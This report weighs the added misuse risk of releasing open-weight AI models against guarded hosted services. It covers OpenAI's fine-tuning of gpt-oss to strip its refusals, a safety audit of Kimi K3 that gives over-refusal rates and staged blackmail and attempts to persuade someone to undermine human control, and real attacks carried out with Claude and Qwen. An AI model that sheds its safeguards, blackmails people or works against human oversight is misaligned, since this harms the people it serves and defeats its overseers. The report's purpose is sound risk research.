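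Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) also tested Evo 2 in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge, and that even before fine-tuning the model held some relevant information despite the filtering. Casper and colleagues cite this work as a sign that filtering out a niche scientific topic gives less durable protection than filtering out a whole field.

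This is a weaker result for filtering than the one from *Deep Ignorance*, where a language model withstood long fine-tuning on biology texts. The data may partly explain the difference, since a good collection of specialist text is expensive to assemble, while scientists routinely share viral genomes. The tests also measured different things, so they don't show that filtering generally fails in biology.

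The provider of a hosted genome model could screen inputs and outputs against the sequences of known dangerous organisms, and could choose not to offer fine-tuning. Publishing the weights gives up both protections. But a predicted sequence is useless to someone who can't build and test it, so the added risk comes mainly from skilled groups, whereas much of the worry about chatbots is about novices.

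### Hacking

A programmer who asks a model to find a software flaw and prove it is real might be about to fix the flaw or use it to break in. The code, the request and the correct answer can be identical in both cases, which differ only in who owns the system and what the programmer does next. Neither has to appear in the conversation.

Blocking such requests therefore turns away many honest users. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 of them a day, 100 of which come from attackers. A filter that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly stops 10% of everyone else would block 90 attackers and 990 honest users, or 11 honest users for each attacker. Far fewer people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, so a provider can filter those requests much more strictly.

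Attackers can also divide the work into parts that look routine, as the espionage group did with Claude. Defenders who paste in evidence of an attack may look more suspicious than the attackers, as Hugging Face found. A filter on single requests therefore prevents less harm in hacking than in biology, so losing it when the weights are released adds less risk.

If a request's wording doesn't show whether it comes from an attacker or a defender, a developer can vet customers to tell them apart, but only while it keeps the weights. A developer that publishes the weights could try to keep the model from learning attack skills by filtering its training data. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether this can work when the same skills are also useful for defence.

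The documented attacks do not show that attackers prefer open models. In addition to the espionage campaign, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The activist who attacked European political organisations also used Claude.

A well-known case with an open model is much more modest. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware that used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands that gathered information from infected computers. It attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to the Russian state hacking group APT28. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so a third party had a chance to notice and stop the hackers. The commands were simple enough that the hackers could probably have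 written them in advance.

Attackers used closed models for far more of the work in these cases. That may be because closed models were better at hacking at the time, but private use of open models is also much harder to detect. The public record therefore almost certainly understates attacks with open models, though nobody knows by how much.

Hackers can try thousands of systems and profit from the few they break into, so cheap, unobserved attempts are valuable to them. A company can repair some of the damage by restoring its files from backups and fixing the vulnerability, but it can't get stolen data back.

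### Ranking the harms

The table ranks harms from the largest plausible added risk to the smallest. The ranking depends on judgements about how bad each harm could be and what difference access to the weights makes. It assumes that the model is good enough to help with the harm, that the alternative is a competently run hosted service, and that no equally capable weights are already public.

Each cell gives a rough judgement of how much one affordance adds to the risk, with the strength of the evidence in brackets. Strong evidence means direct observation of what offenders do, moderate means relevant tests or a few known cases, and weak means mostly reasoning.

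Biological weapons rank first because of the possible death toll, although the evidence for that risk is among the weakest. Someone who thinks a model is very unlikely to be decisive in a biological attack would rank hacking or child abuse imagery first. Fraud and propaganda rank last because closed services are already cheap enough for most campaigns.

| Harm | Remove safeguards | Fine-tune without review | Use unobserved | Use without quotas | Keep a copy for good |
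|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Biological weapons | High (moderate) | Medium (moderate) | High (weak) | Low (weak) | High (weak) |
| 2. Hacking | Medium (moderate) | Medium (moderate) | High (moderate) | Medium (weak) | Medium (weak) |
| 3. Sexual images of children | High (strong) | High (strong) | High (strong) | Medium (weak) | High (moderate) |
| 4. Sexual images of real adults | Medium (moderate) | Medium (moderate) | Low (moderate) | Low (weak) | Medium (weak) |
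| 5. Fraud and propaganda | Low (moderate) | Low (weak) | Medium (moderate) | Low (moderate) | Low (weak) |

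## Attempts to measure the difference

No published study seems to have measured how much more harm people could do with a model's weights than with a well-guarded hosted version of the same model. The most thorough related work is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, which tested how dangerous the model could become in the hands of a well-funded attacker. It covers the open-weight side in detail but leaves out the hosted side.

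### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Before the release, Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at the company trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes the attacker they had in mind as someone who has technical expertise, good tools for reinforcement learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

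The team first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while it worked and to answer specialist questions. In early experiments, it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they trained it on that too.

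For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. The model could search the web, but the team blocked sites that contained the solutions.

Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of o3, a closed OpenAI model. In the biology tests they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what a skilled attacker might get by jailbreaking o3.

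### What the tests found

The paper shows most of its biology scores as charts. A summary on the website Paper Notes lists them as numbers, which may be slightly inaccurate. The first two figures for human experts come from the paper, and the third from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test (scores in %) | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning | Best other open model | o3 without refusals | Human experts |
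|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | 0 | 71.5 | 76.8 | 72.0 | 20 |
| Correcting published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 39.2 | 54 |
| Correcting unpublished lab procedures | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The released model scored zero on the long questions because it refused to answer them. Removing the refusals raised its score to 62.5%, and web browsing and extra biology training added another 9 points. On the two laboratory tests, where refusals weren't a problem, all the training together added less than 3 points. At least on these biology tests, then, an attacker with millions of dollars would have gained fairly little over someone who had only removed the refusals.

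According to the paper, o3 beat the fine-tuned gpt-oss on every internal biology test except one about practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, where gpt-oss led by a point. OpenAI's model card has o3 ahead on that test too. The paper's results are for a nearly final version of gpt-oss and the model card's are for the released one, which may explain the difference. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

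The hacking training achieved even less. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored 3 points below o3, and its small gain over the original gpt-oss could be due to chance. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

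Repeated attempts would help an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimate that solving three-quarters of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. A well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws could pay for that many attempts, but making them against a live system would probably attract attention.

The team also looked at whether limiting the training data had helped. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. With the refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, so the cut seems to have made little difference.

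Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already publicly available, but would not substantially advance it. In the version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they call the net new harm "limited". They did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. Underestimating them would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't weaken the case for release.

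### METR's review

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, was one of three outside reviewers of the method. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the six. For example, METR asked for training data more like the ProtocolQA test, and OpenAI added laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes.

o3 had already beaten the expert level on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so passing that one might have led OpenAI to classify a model as "High" capability. OpenAI uses that term for a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

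The remaining urgent recommendation was to set clear criteria for that label. OpenAI told METR that it had set biology thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model came to the threshold. In a 2025 post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, Ryan Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3 would exceed such a threshold if testers drew out its full capabilities. If he is right, gpt-oss could score below o3 and still exceed the threshold.

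METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and its account needed OpenAI's approval before publication. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed, or a biology start-up that heavily retrained the model for its own purposes and then published the result.

### Why the study doesn't compare open and hosted access

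To measure the added risk of publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI would also have had to test gpt-oss behind the classifiers, account checks and monitoring of a hosted service. The comparison with o3 can't replace that test, because o3 is a different model and the version used in the biology tests didn't refuse requests either. The scores therefore show only which model is more capable without safeguards.

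The study helps put an upper limit on the added risk. If gpt-oss can't give much help even after malicious fine-tuning, publishing it can't add much risk. But that conclusion depends on a threshold nobody outside OpenAI has seen, and on how accurately written tests predict what someone could do in a laboratory.

One reviewer proposed testing how well open models could answer the questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI declined, partly because closed models already answered nearly all of its test questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. Any study of safeguards that relies on such stand-ins has this problem, because safeguards are not meant to block harmless questions.

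Other developers have also compared models with one another instead of comparing forms of access. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters to baselines including gpt-oss. Meta's model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges and gpt-oss solved 11. In some cases gpt-oss gave general advice instead of carrying out the attack, which may have lowered its score.

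Fine-tuning might remove that behavior, but Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning, assuming that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Most people are not, but they can download a copy that an expert has altered.

Open models have since become much better at hacking than the ones in OpenAI's study. GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about ten months after o3, on the UK AI Security Institute's short hacking tasks. Kimi K3 completed one attack on a simulated company network, whereas neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of OpenAI's simulated attacks unaided. The networks were different, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, OpenAI's 2025 result for gpt-oss is a poor guide to the risk of publishing a leading model's weights in late 2026.

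### Testing one model both ways

A better method is to send the same requests to one model twice, once through its developer's guarded service and once running from the bare weights. Some studies have done part of this. Dombrowski and colleagues compared the same models with and without refusals, but did not test them behind a hosted service. In its chemical weapons test, Anthropic compared Claude with and without classifiers, but left the refusals in place both times.

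The small *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) came closer to measuring the difference. It tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service, which filters requests, and through Together, a third-party host that ran the official weights without such a filter.

| Result for Kimi K3 | Moonshot's filtered service, reasoning on | Official weights at Together, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 98% | 86.5% |
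| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4% |
| Attempts to persuade someone to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22–26% |

On these figures, 2% of unsafe requests got through the filtered service and 13.5% got an answer from the weights, nearly seven times as many. But the filtered service also refused most of the harmless requests, so few customers would accept it for that kind of question.

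The audit can't show how much of the difference came from the filter, because Kimi K3's option to reason before answering was switched on in Moonshot's service and off at Together. Agarwal warns that both the reasoning and the filter may have suppressed bad behaviour. Testing the weights with reasoning switched on would have helped separate the two effects.

Even without that flaw, the audit would not measure the added risk, because nobody had removed the refusals from the weights and the blackmail test concerns the model's own conduct rather than misuse by a person. The audit's appendix also lists refusal-test scores that are hard to reconcile with those in the table.

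Agarwal also had some trouble with monitoring. The audit sent questions from a biology test to OpenAI models, which it used for comparison and to grade answers. OpenAI let the requests through but revoked the account's key about two days later for prohibited biological use. A researcher who tests a hosted service realistically may therefore lose access partway through unless the provider has agreed to the study.

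A study's result could also depend on whether it compares the weights with the model's API or with its website. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found systematic differences between how companies moderate a model through an API and how they moderate what is ostensibly the same model on a website.

### A simple formula

The number of people who get lasting help from a model with something harmful is roughly

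people who want to misuse it × share who obtain access × share of those who get past the safeguards × share of those whom nobody cuts off

The table applies this to 1,000 people who want to misuse the same model. All the numbers are invented.

| How the model is available | Obtain access | Get past the safeguards | Not cut off | People who get lasting help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, strong safeguards | 100% | 5% | 50% | 25 |
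| Hosted, weak safeguards | 100% | 80% | 90% | 720 |
| Downloaded weights | 60% | 100% | 100% | 600 |

Downloaded weights help 24 times as many people as the hosted service does if the service's safeguards are strong. If the safeguards are weak, the weights seem to help fewer people than the service does, because 400 of the 1,000 people can't run the model themselves.

That apparent benefit is misleading, because publishing the weights doesn't normally end hosted access. The other 400 can still use the developer's service or a third-party host. If the safeguards there are weak, 288 of them get lasting help, for a total of 888. If the safeguards are strong, only 10 do, for a total of 610. Publishing the weights therefore gives lasting help to 168 more people when hosted safeguards are weak and 585 more when they are strong.

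The formula also shows what each affordance contributes. Starting from the strong hosted service, the ability to remove safeguards raises the share who get past them from 5% to 100%, which alone increases the number of people from 25 to 500. Unobserved use raises the share who aren't cut off from 50% to 100%, which alone increases the number from 25 to 50. Both together would give 1,000, but only 60% can run the model, which leaves 600. Because copies are permanent, a provider can't reduce that 60% by withdrawing the model, and the share may grow as hardware gets cheaper.

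Adding skills through fine-tuning and having no quotas mostly affect how much harm each person does, so the formula needs another factor, the average harm per person. Suppose someone using the hosted service causes $10,000 of damage on average, and someone with the weights causes $20,000 because they can send more fraudulent messages. The 720 people on the weakly guarded service would then cause $7.2 million of damage, and the 600 with the weights would cause $12 million.

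Researchers can estimate how many people get past a service's safeguards by hiring people to try, and providers could use their own records to estimate how many users they cut off. Estimating how many people want to misuse a model is much harder.

Greenblatt directly estimated the deaths that would result from releasing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He thought release would cause perhaps 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards had that ability. He started from Covid-19's death toll of around 30 million and assumed that release would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%.

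A rise of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take a rise of about 0.33% or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic. Greenblatt doesn't show how he got 0.1%, and he calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many moderately competent people would attempt an attack. One reader objected that terrorists already have cheap ways to do enormous damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk, but he worried that a few well-publicised attacks could inspire others.

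Despite the estimate, he thought releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, mainly by helping outside researchers work on the risk of AI systems escaping human control. Another reader doubted this because they had found little safety research that used the largest open models.

### Why counting incidents can mislead

Counting real cases of misuse by the kind of model used may not give a fair comparison, because many of the most detailed public cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI and mostly concern those companies' own models. The companies can report these cases because they can see them. *The Open-Weight Problem*, a commentator's post, points out that there is typically no way to know when someone uses a model on their own computer to plan an attack.

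Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people misuse a hosted model in a year and 3,000 misuse downloaded ones. The provider detects 20% of the first group and publishes a quarter of those cases, so the public hears about 50. Police and researchers discover 0.5% of the second group, so the public hears about 15. The published record contains more than three times as many cases involving the hosted model, even though three times as many people misused downloaded models.

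Publishing a model's weights could make its misuse record look better. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only as a hosted service for 11 days before publishing the weights. If people with harmful aims then moved to private copies, Moonshot would have seen less misuse on its own service even if total misuse was rising.

The bias can also go the other way and overstate open models' share of misuse. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation can read forums where offenders discuss their tools, so open models are prominent in the evidence on sexual images of children. Providers may also leave out cases that embarrass them.

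A fairer count would start from the harm and work back to the model. Police who seize a fraudster's computer could record which hosted services and downloaded models the fraudster used. Security companies can sometimes trace malware to a model, as Ukraine's computer emergency team did when it traced one program to an open-weight Qwen model. These counts would still miss offenders who were never caught, but finding a case would depend less on whether a provider was monitoring use.

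### A study that would do better

A developer could measure much more of the difference before publishing a model. It could recruit people with different levels of skill and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would use the hosted service with all its safeguards. Another would use the weights, including a copy from which experts had already removed the refusals, because somebody would probably share one soon after a real release. The third would have only web search and older open models, as a baseline for measuring how much the new model adds. All groups would have the same time and budget, and the reasoning settings would be the same in both groups using the new model.

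The tasks would have to be harmless but blocked. The developer could choose a safe subject, then train the hosted model to refuse questions about it and the classifiers to block them. Anthropic, for example, could add the subject to its classifiers' constitution and retrain them. This would avoid the problem OpenAI raised, that closed models answer harmless questions.

The study should run for weeks or months, since account bans and fixes to safeguards make little difference to a project that takes an afternoon. The researchers would mix the participants' accounts with those of ordinary customers, without telling the staff who monitor for misuse which accounts were part of the study. They would then record how many participants finished the project, how good the results were, what they cost and when the provider cut anyone off. Counting only refusals would miss participants who got an answer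 that didn't work.

Smaller differences take more participants to detect. If 5% of participants succeeded through the hosted service and 60% succeeded with the weights, about 15 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the rates were 50% and 60%, the study would need nearly 400 in each group. A small study that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that hosted safeguards have no effect.

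The developer should also say beforehand what result would lead it to withhold the weights, and let outside reviewers publish their findings without its approval. Both were missing from the gpt-oss review. The study still wouldn't show how many people want to misuse the model, so anyone calculating expected harm from its results would need a range of guesses for that number.

UK AISI and CAISI could run a simpler version now by repeating their July 2026 hacking tests on the public versions of the American models, with the system-level safeguards left on. This could show how much those safeguards prevent, at least when nobody is trying hard to get around them. Adding a team of skilled attackers would make the test more realistic.
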